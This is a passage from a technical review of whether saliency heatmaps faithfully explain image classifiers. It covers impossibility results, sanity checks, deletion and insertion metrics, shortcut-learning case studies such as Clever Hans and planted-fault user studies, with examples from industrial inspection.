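The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For one very simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing, and so did the simpler methods, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, such as credit applications,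 the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

These image experiments are limited evidence about inspection screens because they sampled ten individual pixels per image. One pixel rarely changes a photograph's score much, whereas an operator looks at a patch of hundreds. The theorem does extend to groups of pixels, but it does not cover Grad-CAM, RISE or the plain gradient, which are not complete. The gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a pixel affects the score, though it can fail for larger changes, as with the saturated scratch.

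*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a separate proof, shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

An engineer can get around the theorems by running the classifier on altered images. To find out whether the sticker affects the score, they can change the sticker and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. For a single feature, n random changes will reveal a real effect with probability

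1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest effect on the score that counts, and L is a limit on how steeply the score can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs find a real effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and they never produce a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs give a probability above 90%, which would take 100 seconds at 5 milliseconds per run. Replacing the whole sticker with bare board takes a single run, but the engineer then learns only about that one change.

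### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a more basic test of whether a heatmap changes at all when the network does. If a map stays the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it cannot help an engineer find a flaw in what the network learned.

The group used networks trained on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, until the whole network was random. After each step they recomputed the maps for the same images and measured how closely they resembled the originals. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has not learned the real connection between images and labels, so its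 maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels. Its maps did not change when the group randomised the weights, and neither did the maps from its combination with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues use. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit.

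With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the group had randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, measured from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 8 and 8. If the trained network's average gradients are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the map is 0, 0, 1.6 and 4. If a random network's are −0.2, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.3, the map is 0, 0, −4 and 2.4. A screen that displays only absolute values would colour the same two pixels in both cases.

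Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. Some of the heatmaps looked very similar to it. Circuit boards are full of edges, so such a heatmap would trace the components neatly whatever network it was meant to explain, and an inspector might mistake the neat outlines for information about how the network reached its decision.

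### The dispute over the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. Because each picture in the digit collection contains one digit on an empty background, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct map for a trained network also marks the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is faithful.

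Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the maps from trained and untrained networks should differ. For one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained and only the espresso after training, so the method passes on this task. They judged the maps by eye. The trained network was right only about 77% of the time, but they got the same result with pictures that combined a digit and a shape, where the networks reached 99%.

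This makes the test more useful for some inspection images than for others. An unchanged map after scrambling is a serious warning for a photograph of a board with 50 components, but it means little for a close-up of a single screw on a plain background, which resembles the digit pictures.

Scrambling the network from the output backwards causes another problem. When only the layers near the output are random, the earlier layers still respond to the same places as before. If one channel has an activation of 100 on a scratch and the others have activations near 1, the scratch will probably still dominate the sum after every channel has received a random weight. A map that still marks the scratch may then be correct for the partly scrambled network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency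 maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may also make a network's response less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient map could then change only because of this noise.

Passing the test proves little, because a program that coloured pixels at random, with new random numbers each time, would pass perfectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new transformer called HiT, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Such maps can still mark the wrong place, as Grad-CAM did with the screw and the lifted pin.

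### Deletion and insertion

A more demanding test removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, in order, and measures how quickly the score falls. The deletion curve plots the score against the share of pixels removed. The area under it is the Deletion AUC, and a low value is good. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, so a high area under its curve, the Insertion AUC, is good. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes both measures as widely used.

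Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, a defect score of 0.9 and a fault at the connector. One heatmap ranks the connector first, and another ranks the regions in the opposite order.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, connector removed first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score, connector removed last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The area under each curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

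connector first: 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.275

connector last: 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.4) = 0.725

Reading the bottom row of the same table from right to left gives the insertion curve of the map that ranks the connector first, because inserting only the connector produces the same picture as removing the other three regions. That picture has a score of 0.7, and the Insertion AUC is 0.725.

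A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that Deletion and Insertion gave contradictory results on natural and medical images, and suspect that the two measure different things. Redundant evidence can cause such a disagreement. On the board with two scratches, either scratch is enough for a defect score of 0.9. If a map ranks one scratch first and the other last, inserting the first scratch brings the score to 0.9 at once, but in the deletion test the score stays at 0.9 until the second scratch is removed at the end.

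### The wafer-map audit

Jia and colleagues applied both measures to maps of semiconductor wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Each pixel of a wafer map shows whether the chip at that position is good or defective, and the classifier names the pattern that the defective chips form, such as a ring or a scratch. The collection, WM-811K, contains 811,457 maps. People have labelled 172,950 of them, and about 85% of those have no defect pattern.

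They trained four families of network three times each, from different random starting weights. ResNet18 (with added attention modules) and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are vision transformers. They made heatmaps with attention rollout for ViT-Tiny and with Grad-CAM for the other three. They then computed deletion curves for 594 wafer maps per family, setting the removed pixels to zero, the value of the background around the wafer. They also deleted pixels in random order, tried RISE on all four families, and repeated the test of rollout and Grad-CAM with blurring instead of zeros.

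| Network and heatmap method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC | Random order | RISE instead | Pixels blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

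The accuracies and the main Deletion AUC are averages over three training runs, while the figures for random order, RISE and blurring come from one run per network.

For the two convolutional networks, deleting pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM was no better at lowering the score than deleting them at random. Deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered the score by an average of 0.05 for ResNet18 and 0.14 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, so an engineer who chose the network by accuracy would have got worse heatmaps. The gap remained when Jia and colleagues looked only at the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly.

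Grad-CAM's failure is surprising, because it passed Adebayo's scrambling test and should be accurate for ResNet-type and DenseNet-type networks. It probably failed because it is accurate only for cells of the last layer. For a 64 × 64 pixel picture, that layer has very few cells (2 × 2 in Swin-Tiny), and the contribution Grad-CAM assigns to a cell can be correct even if the pixels directly beneath that cell hardly matter.

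The heatmap method seems more at fault than the networks. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, the Deletion AUC rose to 0.492, about the same as for random order. With RISE, it was close to 0.1 for all four networks. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero, as the test does to score them.

With blurring instead of zeros, both convolutional networks overtook both transformers, and ResNet18 ranked first. Jia and colleagues call this a reversal, though the new order is not exactly the opposite of the old one. They argue that zeros suit wafer maps because they erase the defective chips completely, whereas blurring can leave a compact cluster partly visible. That would penalise rollout in particular, because its maps concentrate on a few small spots.

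The ranking changed again on photographs of industrial products from MVTec AD, where the networks classified parts as good or defective. When deleted pixels were set to zero, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best Deletion AUC of the original pairings (0.413) and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst (0.770). RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, and finer masks did not generally improve it. Each network in this part of the study was trained once, after pretraining on everyday photographs.

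The study is a preprint from May 2026 with only three training runs per family, so its rankings are less dependable than its more general finding that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of network, heatmap method and fill. Because of this, an engineer can't choose the most faithful method from a published table, but can run the deletion test on their own classifier, using more than one fill and comparing the results with random order. If a heatmap does no better than random order under any sensible fill, there is little reason to believe it shows what the classifier used.

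### Why blanked pixels are a problem

The deletion test has the same weakness as occlusion, in that the score may fall simply because the altered picture looks unnatural. Nielsen and colleagues point out that replacing pixels creates sharp contrasts that were not in the network's training images.

In inspection images, the fill may also look like a defect. If the software "removes" a connector by painting over it in the colour of the bare board, the image shows a board with a missing connector, and a good classifier should raise its defect score.

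Some researchers retrain the network on images with missing pixels, but they are then testing a different network. Instead of removing pixels, Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best on their test. This is unsurprising because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a very small change alters the score fastest.

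*Back to the Baseline* (2025) measures how much the fill matters for everyday photographs. It ranked several attribution methods for a vision transformer under nine fills, using 6,000 heatmaps. The ranking by Deletion AUC depended so heavily on the fill that the paper calls the measure unreliable, both for this network and for a ResNet50. The ranking by Insertion AUC varied less with the fill, though it varied more for the transformer than for the ResNet50.

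Researchers still use these scores to rank new methods for vision transformers, but not all compute them the same way. *DAVE* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so high values of its "pixel deletion" score are good. As the connector example shows, this amounts to an insertion curve read backwards, provided the fill is the same. Comparing DAVE's scores directly with those of Jia and colleagues would lead to the wrong conclusion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills the missing pixels with the average colour, and its own method, SEAMS, gets the best Insertion AUC on two vision transformers. It adds a second check that keeps only the top 10% or 20% of pixels and estimates the rest.

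*Learn to Rank* trains an attribution method directly to score well on Deletion and Insertion, so high scores on these tests are no longer independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

### Comparing heatmaps with expert outlines

Heatmaps can also be compared with outlines people have drawn around the real fault. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the area inside both the outline and the marked part of the heatmap, divided by the area inside at least one of them. On the MVTec AD photographs, Jia and colleagues got the highest overlap from rollout on ViT-Tiny, at 0.244, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the Grad-CAM pairings. The same pairing had the worst Deletion AUC of the four, so the maps that best matched the real faults were the worst at showing which pixels affected the score.

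The overlaps look low partly because of how Jia and colleagues computed them. They set the cut-off at the middle value of each heatmap, so a typical map counts as marking half of the photograph. If a scratch covers 5% of the photograph, even a heatmap that gives the scratch's pixels its highest values reaches an overlap of only 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how precisely any of them locates a fault.

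Comparing a heatmap with a person's outline tests its plausibility, because the outline shows where that person thinks the evidence is. Suppose a classifier rejects a circuit board because of a repair sticker, while the real fault is a cracked joint. A faithful heatmap marks the sticker and does not overlap the outline of the crack. A program that always marked solder joints, without using the classifier, would score higher. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses insertion and deletion to test whether the marked pixels drive the prediction, and measures plausibility separately by comparing the maps with data on where people look.

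An outline can test whether a heatmap is faithful only if the researcher knows what the network must have used. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs come close to meeting this condition, because a network cannot reliably find the right label without using the espresso. With real inspection images, researchers can rarely be so sure. A classifier may have learned to recognise defective boards by the cracks, the stickers or the lighting, and researchers cannot tell which from an outline of the crack.

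A heatmap's overlap with the real fault is useful in itself to an operator. But experiments have found that automatic scores such as overlap poorly predict how well people perform with the heatmaps.

### Changing the map without changing the verdict

A heatmap can change while the classifier's verdict stays the same, as Smilkov and colleagues showed with their slightly shifted picture. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups, led by Ghorbani and by Kindermans, who showed that an attacker can make such changes deliberately.

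The impossibility proof implies that someone could also manipulate a heatmap by altering the model instead of the image. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any complete and linear method, a model can keep the same behaviour around a given photograph while a chosen feature receives any attribution value. Only the model's response to distant inputs has to change. In the example with the spot, model D gives the same scores as model A near the photograph, but its heatmap no longer shows the spot.

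In principle, a supplier could use this to hide a classifier's dependence on repair stickers. The scores on the inspection line would look normal, and the heatmap would not highlight the stickers. An engineer could still discover the dependence by photographing the same board with and without a sticker and comparing the scores.

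## Engineers looking for faulty models: case reports and controlled tests

An engineer can test whether a classifier depends on repair stickers only after someone has thought of the stickers. Heatmaps are supposed to help before that, by drawing attention to parts of the image that nobody had considered. They have done this in published cases, but they helped much less when researchers planted faults in classifiers and asked people to judge the models.

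### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both had learned to recognise horses, cars and other everyday things from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Both did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

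Layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps marked the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they marked the lower left corner of some photographs, where a small copyright tag named the source. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection and rarely on other pictures. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the classifier could use the tag there too, and its high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

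The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made the Fisher vector classifier's decision much weaker but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Because these edits confirmed what the heatmap had suggested, the conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag holds even if relevance propagation is unfaithful in other cases.

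### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and an engineer who checks 50 may miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. SpRAy computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and shape, and measures how similar they are. Because it compares heatmaps rather than photographs, pictures of very different horses end up in the same group if the same corner is red in all their heatmaps.

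The grouping method, spectral clustering, starts from a table W of the similarities between maps. In its simplest form, it subtracts W from a table D that has each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, which are numbers computed from this table, indicate how many groups there are. Suppose two heatmaps highlight a tag and two highlight a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Each map then has a total similarity of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 to the other three, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Two small values followed by a jump suggest two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues use such jumps to decide which classes to examine more closely.

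SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because converting all the maps to the same shape put it in different places.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows only that SpRAy can find a known shortcut without being told where it is. SpRAy's more impressive result was finding an unknown shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled the margins of oblong photographs. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues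 had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the way the software filled the margins had a strong effect on the network's output.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger collections by plotting each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional chart, where an engineer can look for clusters by eye. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies SpRAy to handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. The heatmaps split into two groups, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. According to the study, heatmaps of individual predictions cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

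SpRAy can also miss faults. It separates heatmaps into groups only if the model treats some images differently from others. If every defective board in the collection has a sticker in the same corner, all the maps look alike and form a single group, so the engineer has to recognise the problem from a typical map. If the stickers are in random places, the maps may not form a group at all, because SpRAy compares them position by position.

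### X-ray markers and power lines

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a medical counterpart to the horse tag. For classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, heatmaps highlighted the image borders and the markers that radiographers place beside the body. These details differ between hospitals, so if most positive images come from one group of hospitals and most negative images from another, a classifier can use them to tell the images apart without learning anything about the disease. Testing on more images from the same hospitals will not expose the problem, but testing on images from a new hospital may.

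Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, use a hypothetical example to illustrate what their software might do. A model checks factory photographs for circuit boards with a missing battery. It has learned that a battery lying next to a board means that none is mounted, which isn't necessarily true. A heatmap that marked the loose battery instead of the empty holder would reveal the mistake.

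Clement, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, used a segmentation network on real inspection images of power lines. The network labels every pixel, in this case as cable or one of three types of tower. It traced cables well against a plain background but struggled when the background contained similar objects, such as white road markings.

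The team compared five heatmap methods from the Grad-CAM family and chose HiResCAM, which had the best faithfulness scores and was the fastest, at about three seconds. The maps suggested that the network used a cable and its immediate surroundings but little of the wider scene. A specialist then recommended changing the training labels by drawing thicker outlines around thin objects such as cables and adding labels for objects that the network confused with them. After the team made these changes and retrained the network, the overlap between predicted and labelled cable pixels (intersection over union) rose from 55.06% to 58.11%. The figures for the towers rose by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

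It is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed to the improvement, because Clement and colleagues did not compare the result with relabelling by a specialist who had seen only the network's mistakes. In segmentation, those mistakes are visible without heatmaps, since the output shows which road markings the network classified as cables. Thicker labels may also raise the score by themselves if the test images have them too, which Clement and colleagues do not address. Suppose a predicted cable is 4 pixels wide and lies one pixel to the side of a label of the same width. The overlap is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. If both are 8 pixels wide, the same error gives 7 ÷ 9 = 78%.

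### Why successful cases give no success rate

Case reports can't show how often heatmaps reveal a shortcut, because they include only some of the shortcuts that people found and few of those they missed. An engineer who looks at 200 heatmaps, sees nothing odd and installs a faulty classifier doesn't know there is a fault to report. The aeroplane margins are a rare exception, because the researchers who missed them later found them by another method and reported it. Case reports also rarely mention the time engineers spend on suspicious patches that turn out to be harmless.

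In earlier research, heatmaps repeatedly exposed shortcuts in demonstrations, but people in experiments struggled to use them to diagnose faulty models. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) argues that the results differed because the analysts in many of the demonstrations already knew or suspected what the shortcut was.

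Tests with planted faults avoid both problems, and they can include sound models to see how often people raise a false alarm.

### Planted faults and 54 quality testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Shown only the backgrounds, the network labelled sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. The researchers computed heatmaps with 15 methods and compared them with the map they expected from a model that used only the background, using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical pictures. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps did show the shortcut. Against a stricter target, a map that marked the whole background evenly,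 most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1.

Heatmaps were less useful for finding wrongly labelled training images. The researchers trained a network with the labels of 10% of its training images swapped, then compared its heatmaps for those images with heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. An engineer looking through heatmaps is therefore unlikely to notice images mislabelled as "defective".

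They also tested 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One of the five models was sound. Of the others, one had learned a shortcut, one had been trained on random labels, one had a scrambled last layer, and one was shown breeds it had never learned. The shortcut model was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas.

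Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels, a scrambled layer or unfamiliar breeds, but they did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They would probably have noticed this without heatmaps. The model with the shortcut was a better test, because it saw the same backgrounds as in training, and its predictions should have looked right. Its average ratings depended on the type of heatmap:

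| Heatmap | Sound model | Model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants preferred the sound model by a clear margin. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. For all three map types, most participants said the faulty model's maps did not mark the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

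Participants never had to accept or reject a model, so these ratings don't give a false-alarm rate. But the average of 2.81 suggests that many people doubted a sound model when they saw its Integrated Gradients heatmaps. The study also had no score-only condition, so it cannot show whether any of the heatmaps was better than no heatmap.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

The 2022 study filled this gap and also varied whether people knew that there might be a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays, on which the model estimated a child's stage of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted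 class:

shortcut score = images that switch ÷ images tested

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut. An engineer can run the same calculation on a real classifier, but only after deciding which tag or sticker to test.

The computer tests compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag. These are the average similarities for the hand X-rays:

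| Images with a tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, which uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, which ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Both models' maps highlighted the tag, though the faulty model's did so more strongly. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (structural similarity 0.76) than the faulty model's were (0.71). An engineer who sees colour on a tag may therefore wrongly suspect a sound model. Part of the reason may be that lettering has many sharp edges, which some heatmap methods trace whatever the network has learned. However, structural similarity measures how alike two pictures look overall, and a person might notice differences that it misses.

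The engineer may also have no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and sound models produced for images without it. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that such differences would still not reveal the presence of a shortcut. In practice, an engineer has one model and no sound version to compare it with, and maps from two sound models trained separately might differ as much.

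*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It offers a score for comparing different types of explanation methods on this task. A high score would show that an explanation contains usable information about the shortcut, but an engineer would still have to recognise it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) plants a shortcut in a model and finds that a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients shows it better than Integrated Gradients alone. That comparison used similarity scores, so it also doesn't show whether an engineer would recognise the shortcut.

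The experiment with people had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps or one of two explanations that are not heatmaps. One of these lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The other, TCAV, measures how sensitive the model is to a concept that the user supplies, such as a set of pictures containing the tag. Participants again rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5, and these are the median ratings:

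| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are ineffective for this purpose, which seems a little too strong. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at least as high as the sound one. The heatmaps seem to have created some doubt, but a typical participant still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, and a company that accepts a rating of 3 would have sold it.

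Warning people about shortcuts did not help those who used heatmaps. Among those who saw only predictions, the warning lowered ratings of the sound model but did not change ratings of the faulty one. Telling engineers to look out for shortcuts may therefore make them more suspicious in general without improving their judgement.

### Shortcuts without a telltale patch

The blurred background was the hardest shortcut to find. Adebayo and colleagues report that all the heatmap methods detected it poorly, and that TCAV failed even when they tested for blur explicitly. Unlike a tag, which has a specific location and a recognisable meaning, a blur is missing detail over a large area. A heatmap that marks this area faintly looks much like one with a little noise.

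A heatmap's colour scale can hide a fault that is spread across the whole image. Suppose the factory photographed all the defective boards in the training set under a warmer lamp, and the classifier has learned the tint. In a 224 × 224 image, the tint adds 5 points to the defect score, spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, or about 0.0001 per pixel. A scratch of 100 pixels adds 1 point, or 0.01 per pixel. If the software stretches the colours to the highest value, the scratch is bright red and the rest of the board looks blank, although the tint contributed five times as much to the score. The tint's larger contribution isn't visible in the picture, but an engineer who uses a complete method, such as Integrated Gradients, can find it by adding up the values inside and outside the scratch.

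Some real shortcuts may be of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. If the scanner affects the contrast or grain of the whole X-ray, highlighting any one region would not reveal the shortcut.

A shortcut can also overlap the defect. Suppose inspectors circle each crack in pen before the boards are photographed for the training set. The classifier may learn to detect the ink, and its heatmap will then mark the cracked area, where an engineer hopes to see it. A coarse Grad-CAM map cannot separate the ink from the crack, and covering the area removes both. The red zeros in the 2026 reproducibility study pose the same problem because the colour is on the digit itself. SpRAy could separate the heatmaps there because half of the zeros had no colour. If inspectors had circled every crack, there would be no such contrast, and the engineer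 would have to test the classifier on photographs of a cracked board without ink and a sound board with ink.

### Live heatmaps in augmented reality

Most of these studies use stored photographs, so an engineer who suspects a fault must make new ones to test it. Stanescu and colleagues built a system that makes this faster. The user wears an augmented-reality headset whose camera sends pictures to an object detector, a network that finds and names objects in a scene. About four times a second, the system computes a heatmap with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and projects it onto the real objects as red points. The user can walk around an object, cover part of it or move it, and watch the detections change. The system thus combines the heatmap with the kind of edit that confirmed the horse tag.

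Six people with machine-learning experience were the first to use the system, looking for weaknesses in detectors for a television remote control and for groceries. Several noticed plausible causes of error. One inspected a cluttered desk and said the heatmap immediately showed which other objects the detector might mistake for a remote control.

Another 16 people, all familiar with AI, then compared the live system with heatmaps on stored images, which they also viewed through the headset. Thirteen preferred the live version, though its average workload rating was higher, at 8.02 against 6.19. Trust ratings were similar, at 3.59 for the live version and 3.72 for stored images. One participant said the live system had reduced their trust because it had revealed more problems, which is a reasonable response to a flawed detector.

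With only 16 participants, the true share of such users who prefer the live version could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The trust results are compatible with anything from a drop of half a point to a rise of a quarter of a point. Stanescu and colleagues did not count the faults people found with each version, so the study doesn't show whether live heatmaps help engineers find more of them. Both versions included heatmaps, so there was also no comparison without them. The participants were AI specialists looking at groceries and desks rather than technicians on a production line.

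## Laboratory experiments on judging and predicting a classifier

Researchers have run dozens of laboratory experiments on how people use heatmaps. The heatmaps made some participants better at spotting a classifier's mistakes, made some worse and made no difference to others. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications to find out why the results differ.

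### The review's rules and counts

The review included only studies that used attribution maps computed by a real method for a real neural network, measured performance, such as accuracy, speed or agreement with the classifier, and compared the heatmaps with something else. Müller left out studies that only asked participants whether they trusted or liked the heatmaps. The criteria also excluded studies with simulated heatmaps, including Müller's own inspection experiments with chocolate moulds.

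The review set no minimum quality standard. Only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis, and Müller thinks that most are open to methodological criticism. The literature search was in February 2024, so the review does not cover later work.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared conditions with and without heatmaps. Of these, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a negative effect and 70% no effect. The shares total more than 100% because one study can report several results, such as a gain in accuracy for one type of image and none for another. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages because a study that found benefits overall and a negative effect in a single condition counts once in each category, whatever the size of the effects.

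### Questions about the classifier and questions about the image

The results depended strongly on the participants' task. In some studies, they had to predict the classifier's output, judge whether it was correct or find out whether the classifier was biased. In others, they had to answer a question about the image itself, such as which bird a photograph showed or whether a scan contained a tumour.

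Heatmaps helped more often with tasks about the classifier than with tasks about the image. They helped most consistently in detecting biases, although people who saw heatmaps in the planted-fault experiments still did not firmly reject the faulty models. For tasks about the image, Müller found hardly any convincing benefit except in teaching, whether the images were easy or difficult. In two experiments, learners who saw heatmaps as feedback while they practised telling similar categories apart, such as species of butterfly, were more accurate in a later test.

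The effect of heatmaps also depended on whether the classifier's prediction was right. In tasks about the classifier, heatmaps mostly helped when the prediction was wrong, and made no difference or did harm when it was right. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the prediction was right.

Müller cites a plausible reason for the results on the classifier. People tend to assume that a picture they find easy is easy for the classifier too. When asked to predict the classifier's label for a clear photograph of a bus, they say "bus" and are usually right without any help. But if the classifier has labelled the picture "building", a heatmap that peaks on the houses behind the bus can help them predict the mistake. When the label is "bus", a heatmap can add little, and an odd-looking patch may lead people to a wrong answer.

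In a task about the image, the heatmap works more like a pointer. When the classifier is right, the heatmap often highlights the feature that matters, which people might otherwise have overlooked. When the classifier is wrong, the heatmap is likely to draw their attention to the wrong place or make the wrong label look well founded. An operator who benefits from heatmaps only when the classifier is right will reject fewer correct predictions but will not catch more of the wrong ones. Underreliance would fall, while overreliance would stay the same or get worse.

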